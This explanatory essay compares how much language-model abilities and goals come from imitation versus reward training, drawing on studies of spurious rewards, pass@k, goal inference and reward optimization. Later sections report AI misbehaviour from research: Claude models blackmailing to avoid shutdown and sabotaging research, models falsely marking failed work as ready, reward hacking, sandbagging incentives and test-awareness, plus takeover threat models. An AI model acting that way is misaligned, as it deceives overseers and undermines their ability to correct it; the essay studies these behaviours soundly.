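| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
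| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Much of the gain seems to come from training the model to use a helpful method more often. The model often works through maths problems by writing Python code, though it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code.

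That can only be part of the explanation, however. If both success rates stayed the same, increasing the share of code to 90% would raise accuracy by 8 points, to about 58%. Even using code every time would add only 11.5 points, so about half of the gain from the coin toss must have another source.

Coin-toss rewards favour no answer on average, so something else must push the model in one direction. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it because no probability can exceed 100%. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

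*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations. The first is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second explanation is that the limit has too small an effect to matter, and that stronger models are harmed less by random rewards because fewer of their answers are wrong. AIME 2025 was written later than the models' training data, and in Shao and colleagues' own tests, the weak and spurious rewards changed scores on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

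Memorised answers can't explain every gain, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two OLMo 2 models, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of midtraining, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later model had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. These averages are better evidence than the best of their 16 runs, which went from 13.5% to 80%, because the best run can only be identified by checking answers. The averages suggest that midtraining had left the model with seldom-used skills that almost any further training could bring out.

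### Twenty steps in a row

The evidence so far favours reweighting, but it comes mostly from problems that the base model sometimes solves. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of a complete solution is 10⁻²⁰, so it will never produce one in practice. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 36%.

| Success rate per step | Complete solution | At least one in 256 attempts |
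|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻²⁰ | practically 0% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.9% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 56% |
| 85% | 4% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 36% | almost 100% |

One side calls this a new ability, because the trained model solves a problem that the base model would not solve in the lifetime of the universe, while the other calls it a reweighting, because every step was already among the base model's likelier choices. Both sides agree on the numbers. Measured by pass@256, the problem goes from out of reach to solved as the success rate per step rises from 60% to 85%, although no step changes qualitatively. If a checker could confirm each step separately, even the base model would finish after about 200 tries, ten for each step.

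The two sides can disagree about whether reward training ever gets from the first row to the last. If only a complete solution is rewarded, the model never receives a reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. Training has to reward partial solutions, or the model has to learn the steps on shorter problems. The model solves a two-step problem of the same kind once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

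### Building up to harder problems

Several experiments show that practice on short problems carries over to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve it with more numbers than in training, and with arrangements of the calculation they hadn't practised.

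Finding an entirely different method seems much harder. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a small model arithmetic puzzles that it could solve by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits one type of puzzle. They fine-tuned one version on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a mixture, and all three solved about 80% of short puzzles. After reward training on longer puzzles, the mixed version solved at least 95% because it had learned when to use each method. The forward version stopped at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%. Neither discovered the other method, although using it would have earned more reward. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required an unfamiliar strategy.

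These were short training runs on small models, and a reward for the final answer gives little guidance towards a new method. More frequent rewards give more guidance. Clay and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-1.7B to produce a particular solution that it initially wrote only about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding the complete solution failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. In a related test, some of the valid solutions the model found differed from those the test's designers had in mind.

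Another option is to show the model a few solutions before reward training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it on reward. On average, pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than in the base models, while ordinary reward training left it 0.5 points lower. This method is partly imitation, because the teacher supplied the missing ideas.

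Longer training may also help. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, reported that a model given prolonged reward training solved problems that the base model failed on no matter how many attempts it had, but the paper's curves only go up to 256 attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives a more recent example, and notes that such gains are reportedly largest where the starting model is weak. It trained a model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. In 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the reward-trained model solved 33 that the fine-tuned starting model didn't, while the starting model solved one that the reward-trained model didn't. The gap between them had narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the starting model might solve some of those 33 with more tries.

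Agents that act, see the result and act again are the closest real counterpart to the 20-step example. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that reward-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, yet their individual actions were no better. From the same position in a coding task, the trained model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% right after a mistake. Starting from such mistakes, it finished 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

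Recovering from errors matters a great deal in long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, and can't repair errors, succeeds in 12% of attempts. If it learns to repair half of its errors, it ends up getting each step right 95% of the time and succeeds in 36% of attempts, even though its first tries at each step are no better. The repairs take extra turns, which may be why the trained agents lost much of their lead when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns.

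They also measured how probable the trained agent's successful runs were under both the trained model and the base model. Under the base model, each of the agent's actions was only slightly less probable than the base model's own actions. Over a whole run, however, the agent's actions were about 10⁹⁹ times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. Some of this difference reflects wording rather than skill, since the calculation includes every word of the agent's reasoning, and a base model could solve the same task in other words.

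Reward training can go beyond human data in some settings. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from random moves and played only against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Self-play in Go always provides successes to learn from, because every game has a winner, even between two beginners, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard proof has no success to learn from.

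### How much comes from imitation?

In July 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that most of language models' abilities still come from imitation. Byrnes accepts that reward training matters a lot in practice and that companies use it because it works, but considers it a small addition to what models learn from imitation.

Byrnes argues that reward training provides much less information per unit of computation than pretraining does. Pretraining supplies a correct answer for every token, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can run to thousands of tokens. He estimates that even if reward training used half of the computation, it might provide only 0.01% of the information.

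Byrnes also compares how much imitation and reward training each raise the probability of success. Suppose imitation raises the chance of completing a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and reward training then raises it to 90%. Imitation has doubled the chance about 322 times, and reward training about 10 times. On the 20-step problem, he thinks that raising each step's probability from 10% to 95% is enough to solve the problem but isn't a new way of solving it.

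Several commenters objected that bits differ in importance. The name of a bakery's best-known pastry takes up bits, while a general habit of checking one's work may take very few and improve thousands of answers. Another commenter asked why companies would devote a fifth or more of their computation to reward training if it contributed so little. Byrnes then reworded a heading to refer to information instead of contribution to capabilities. That seems right, because it keeps the measurement and drops an inference that didn't follow from it. Counting doublings also doesn't measure importance. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useless for most purposes, and the last ten doublings make it useful.

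Another argument is that models still reason in mostly readable language. Imitation would produce readable reasoning, while rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep it readable. One commenter replied that mathematicians also write in familiar terms about ideas that are new to them, so readable text doesn't rule out new ways of thinking. Byrnes answered that this allows for some novelty but not a complete transformation. He hasn't yet seen language models learn as AlphaGo Zero did, by building a whole body of knowledge from rewards.

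### Open problems in mathematics

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, some of them decades old. The proofs were new, so the systems can't have copied them from their training data. This rules out the strongest form of the imitation view, that a model can only return answers people have already given.

These proofs don't show which part of training made them possible. A base model can already generalise beyond its training data, and a new proof may be a long chain of familiar steps. Byrnes observed that mathematicians with the right background could quickly follow earlier AI results, which suggests that those results combined existing ideas in new ways. But many proofs by people do the same, and mathematicians still call them discoveries. For some results, apparently including one on the Jacobian conjecture, the developers hadn't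 released the model's reasoning, so outsiders couldn't see how it reached the answer.

Dividing the credit would require knowing how many attempts the system made, what help it had from people and proof checkers, and whether its training included expert solutions to similar problems. It would also require access to the base model. A useful test would give the base model the proof up to each difficult point and count how often it finds the next step. Counting how often it writes the whole proof would reveal little, because it almost certainly never does, whichever side is right. A 10% success rate at each difficult point would resemble the 20-step example. If the rate at the decisive step were one in a billion, it would be hard to say that training had merely made an existing habit more common.

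## What do data and reward tell us about a model's goals?

Even when a model finds a proof, it may be unclear what, if anything, the model was aiming for. One workable definition is that a system has a goal if it keeps bringing about the same outcome when circumstances change, even when its usual action stops working. Suppose two policies both choose B every time, so counting their choices can't distinguish them. B's success rate then falls from 70% to 10%. If both policies receive the latest results, one that aims at success will switch to A, while one that only has a habit of choosing B will keep choosing it.

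### Frequent choices

A model doesn't necessarily value what it often says or does. The clone of the first group usually chooses A only because its demonstrators did, and we can't tell from their choices alone what they wanted. The small Gemma model favoured the most repeated button even though another button had given better rewards.

A more careful approach is to fit values to a model's choices and check whether they predict new choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a small maze, collecting a key and opening a door on the way to a goal. At every step it received a text description of the whole maze and chose one of four directions. The researchers assumed exponential choice, with the value of each move depending on the situation it leads to, and fitted values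 for those situations to the model's moves, using its internal activity as the input.

On new cases, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves when it had to answer at once and 45.2% when it reasoned first. Random guessing would predict 25%. The immediate answers therefore showed almost no consistent preference of the kind the method is designed to detect.

Okcu and colleagues also decoded the model's belief about its situation from its internal activity. Their "belief-action gap" measures how much lower the fitted value of the chosen move is than that of the best move under that belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the wall blocked its way, so inferring its preferences from those moves alone would be misleading.

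The exact size of the gap means less than its existence. Calculating the size requires assuming that the fitted values are the model's real ones, although they mispredict more than half of its moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately with and without reasoning, so the two scales may differ. The study covers only one model and one maze layout.

A model's written reasoning isn't a full record of its decision either. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and forced a choice, they found that the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through. Where the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had usually settled several hundred tokens earlier.

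### Reward as a goal

In a policy gradient, the reward is only a number that scales a change to the network's weights. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that such training shapes what an agent does without necessarily making the agent care about reward. The reward may therefore not be better evidence of a model's goal than the data, even though developers chose the reward and training pushed the model towards it.

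Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason for it to then seize the button, since no update has strengthened a plan to do so. If the robot cares about getting rubbish into bins, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

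Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded destination is always the only red object, training favors agents that seek the destination or red things as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people have other aims.

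Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require it to explore far more than a real agent would. Similarly, people who never try a drug don't become addicted to it, however rewarding it may be.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition makes it possible to test whether an agent is a reward optimizer. Turner doesn't rule out reward as a goal, and expects intelligent agents to care about it somewhat, but less than about other things.

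The argument is strongest for a network that chooses actions. A value network represents reward, because it estimates the return, but it doesn't choose actions by itself. In PPO, the value network helps compute the updates, and the trained policy can run without it. AlphaGo, by contrast, uses its value network when choosing each move, so estimates of winning directly guide its play. Turner limits the essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. Even so, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

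Turner also says the essay doesn't analyse reward training that starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap, because such a model was already trained on text about rewards, graders and tests. If it reasons about them during a task and this raises its score, the updates will strengthen that reasoning, just as they strengthened the robot's tidying. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model reasoned more about grading and oversight as reward training for capabilities went on. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

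A model may think about a grader without wanting a high grade for its own sake, just as a student may study the marking scheme in order to become a doctor. OpenAI acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether a model wants the grade as an end or as a means to something else.

Cheating also doesn't show whether a model's goal is reward. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, earned reward for them and then used them more often. This could happen even if the models had no representation of reward, and Turner's account would predict it once the exploit had occurred.

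### Goals from imitation

Reward training doesn't guarantee that a model has a goal, and prediction might seem even less likely to produce one. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes this view of prediction in *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton considers the ability to achieve goals the essence of intelligence. When Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next. On this view, a model without a goal has no standard for which action is right, so imitation can't even give it a useful first guess about what to do.

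Patel objected that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case, closer to computation than to learning how the physical world behaves.

Sutton is right about the pretraining objective, because a model's prediction has no effect on the next token in a recorded document. But once the model writes text or runs commands, its outputs do have effects, which depend on the people it learned to imitate.

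Suppose that A is the better action in half of all months and B in the other half. Specialists check the latest results and choose the better action 80% of the time, so A and B are equally common over the whole record. A clone that also receives the latest results will predict the specialists best if it gives the currently better action a probability of 80%. Its choice then changes with the results, and it pursues success about as reliably as the specialists do, even though it was not trained on reward.

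A commenter on a post by gwern makes the same point about language models, saying that a good predictor has to simulate goal-directed agents. The commenter still expects the predictor to be less goal-directed than a model trained on its own successes, because the predictor must also account for everything else people might do.

A goal acquired this way may also appear only when the prompt suggests a certain kind of character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than reward training that had accidentally encouraged the behavior. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model couldn't use tools. When the model had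 to act on its own, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories.

One experiment supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, tested on whether it would sabotage research, misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The same weights produced different rates of sabotage, so no single rate shows what the model values.

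### Is imitation safe and reward dangerous?

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is "ruthless", meaning indifferent to other people except where they affect its own aims. Byrnes points out that random actions almost never build a company or found a new science, so something must explain how an AI that does such things finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice: imitation of skilled people, and consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them.

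Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are consequentialist and therefore ruthless by default. An algorithm instructed to make people happy would search for whatever makes happiness most likely, which could include drugging them. A penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Imitators don't have this problem by default, because most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless.

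He still doesn't expect imitation to keep superintelligence safe, because he thinks imitation alone can't produce it. He expects that either language models will continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence first, which he considers more likely, or someone will change language models so that they can go far beyond human data. In both cases, he argues, the extra ability has to come from consequentialism, which will make the AI ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

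Humans are the hardest case for this argument, since they learn from consequences and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts, and thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI similar ones. His claim is therefore about the rewards developers currently know how to write, and doesn't rule out better ones.

How ruthless a reward-trained policy becomes also depends on where it starts and how hard training pushes. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.9 on average and a harmful trick earns 1, and the reference model uses the trick once in a million attempts. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the odds of the trick are

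10⁻⁶ × exp(0.1/β)

With β at 0.1, the trick still appears in only about three in a million attempts. It appears in 2% of attempts at 0.01 and in more than 99% at 0.005, although the reward is the same in all three cases. Training without a penalty removes this limit on the trick's frequency, but the trick still has to occur during training before the updates can strengthen it. Byrnes is concerned with systems that search very hard, so training without a penalty is closest to his case.

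Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* points out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. Better imitation should make this outcome less likely, so anyone who predicts it needs to explain convincingly how the imitation would fail.

Cohen and Hutter respond to six such accounts, most of which involve a part of the system pursuing its own goals. In one, a good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, so it develops an inner agent whose goal is accurate prediction. That agent might then take over the world to get more resources for predicting.

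They answer that the agent would need some idea of what its choices affect. In its experience, its choices have only affected the computation it is part of. The theory that they affect nothing else explains this experience, and is simpler than the theory that they also control a computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Even if the agent knows a great deal about Earth, it has no evidence that its choices can affect anything there, so it would have no reason to attempt a takeover.

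In another account, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert a few well-timed false observations to gain influence over our world. To match the data, these beings would have to pick our world out of the many they might want to influence. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor could drop the beings from the hypothesis and assume that the data come from a world chosen at random from those many. A good predictor should prefer this simpler hypothesis, which predicts no sabotage.

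These replies are plausible, but they address only the risk of extinction from advanced systems that imitate humans well. If one person in 10,000 would resort to blackmail in some situation, a faithful imitator placed in a million such situations would do it about 100 times. A model trained on internet text also learns to continue stories about fictional machines, which may do things that no human has done. *How would a language model become goal directed* makes the more careful claim that imitation poses little risk as long as the person imitated has good aims.

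Changing whom a model imitates can greatly change its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues started with a version of Claude that misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three kinds of dilemma. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

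The quality of the reasoning in the examples mattered more than how closely they resembled the test. In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the AI, which faced no dilemma itself, gave careful answers based on the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Three million tokens of this data brought the rate to about 1%, matching 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

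In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. After ordinary chat training, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of runs, compared with 65% without the extra documents. None of these comparisons changed a reward, so data alone can change a model's behaviour. But Claude wrote the data and a judge filtered some of it, so what the model learned to imitate still depended on judgements of value.

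The effects of such training may survive later training on reward. A commenter on Byrnes' post suggests that a model built on imitation might keep human-like aims as it becomes more capable. Kutasov and colleagues give some support for this, reporting that the improvements lasted through reward training and that alignment continued to improve during it. Alignment also improved during reward training without the extra data, so in this case at least, reward training was not the source of the bad behavior.

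Byrnes imagines a much longer process, in which millions of AIs spend thousands of years sealed in a simulated world and are expected to produce new sciences, as humans did. He argues that the choice of which new ideas to keep must depend on the ideas' consequences, and that the influence of pretraining would fade as new learning accumulated. Anthropic's results show that good character can survive an ordinary course of reward training, which included rewards for harmless behaviour. They don't test his prediction, and nobody has run anything like the experiment he describes.

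### Tests that separate data from reward

Developers can find out what the reward contributes by training copies of one model on different rewards, and what the data contribute by using the same reward to train models built on different data. The running example allows both comparisons at once. The table gives B's probability after perfect training with β = 0.1. Action A always has a value of 0.4, while B has a value of 0.7, or 0.3 if each use carries a penalty of 0.4.

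| Demonstrators | B's value is 0.7 | B's value is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First group (chose B 10% of the time) | 69% | 4% |
| Second group (chose B 80% of the time) | 99% | 60% |

Data and reward both affect B's probability. Lowering B's value reduces its log-odds by 4.0 for either group, and switching from the first group to the second raises them by 3.6 at either value. This regularity is harder to see in the percentages, because the same change in value lowers B's probability by 65 points in one group and 39 in the other. Whether data or reward matters more depends on β, which sets how much a change in value shifts the log-odds relative to a change in data.

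If changing the reward changes a model's behavior, the reward caused the difference. This doesn't show that the model represents the reward or has it as a goal, since each reward may have strengthened different habits. If the behavior stays the same, the reward may still matter, because training may have been too short, the penalty too strong, or the rewarded action too rare for the model to try.

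The comparison also needs a copy of the model trained on random rewards. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, so only the rest of that gain can be attributed to the information correct rewards gave about the answers.

If models built on different data still behave differently after the same reward training, the data left a lasting effect. That effect could be a goal, a skill, or a different set of starting frequencies. If the models behave alike, they may still have different goals that favour the same action. For example, two groups of agents could both learn to walk to the red object, one because it is red and the other because it is the destination.

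We can tell such agents apart only in new situations, and we should test the model after training, so that it can't learn the answer from new rewards. Suppose action A was the most common choice in the data and action B earned the most during reward training. The model then chooses between A, B and a new action, C, after being given reliable results showing that C now succeeds most often.

| Choice | What it suggests | What could also explain it |
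|---|---|---|
| A | Imitation of the data | The model aims at success but misread the results |
| B | A habit strengthened by reward | The model aims at success but trusts its experience more than the new results |
| C | Use of evidence about success | Imitation of people who follow evidence |

A single choice proves little, so testers should vary the labels, the order and the wording, and reverse the results in some cases. If the model keeps choosing whatever succeeds, success predicts its behavior better than any particular action does. Even then, the last row would remain ambiguous, because a model that perfectly imitates someone who pursues success is hard to distinguish from a model that pursues success itself. This ambiguity may not matter for predicting what the model will do in similar cases, but it does matter in cases where the people it imitates would have stopped.

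Choosing C still wouldn't show that reward is the model's goal, because succeeding and earning reward normally go together. Based on Turner's criterion, a test could separate them by offering one action that completes the task without earning reward and another that earns reward without completing the task. A model that reliably chooses the rewarded action across many kinds of task would count as a reward optimizer. If it does so only in programming, it may have learned a trick for programming tests.

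Researchers can also change what a model believes about the grader. *Why do models task game* (2026) asked models to make a chart program faster without changing its output. The models were told to mark the work ready only if they succeeded, but the automatic check for this was switched off. DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes marked failed work as ready. Whether it cheated in such tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether partial success earned points. A fixed habit wouldn't vary with such beliefs. Wanting a high score would explain the pattern, but so would imitating people who cut corners when nobody is checking.

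The study also found behaviour that is hard to explain as following instructions. Some models kept improving a program after learning that no further work was needed, which looks more like a drive to complete tasks than a wish to please the user. Their written reasoning often didn't help identify the motive. For example, before giving a misleading report, a model might write only that it was about to summarise its work.

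OpenAI varied the incentive in a similar way. In one version of a test, it told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in another that scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose.

A model that recognises a test can also behave well only because it is being tested. In an OpenAI test that tempted the model to falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% of runs late in reward training to 0.7% in the released model. Reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned better reasons for behaving well or only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.
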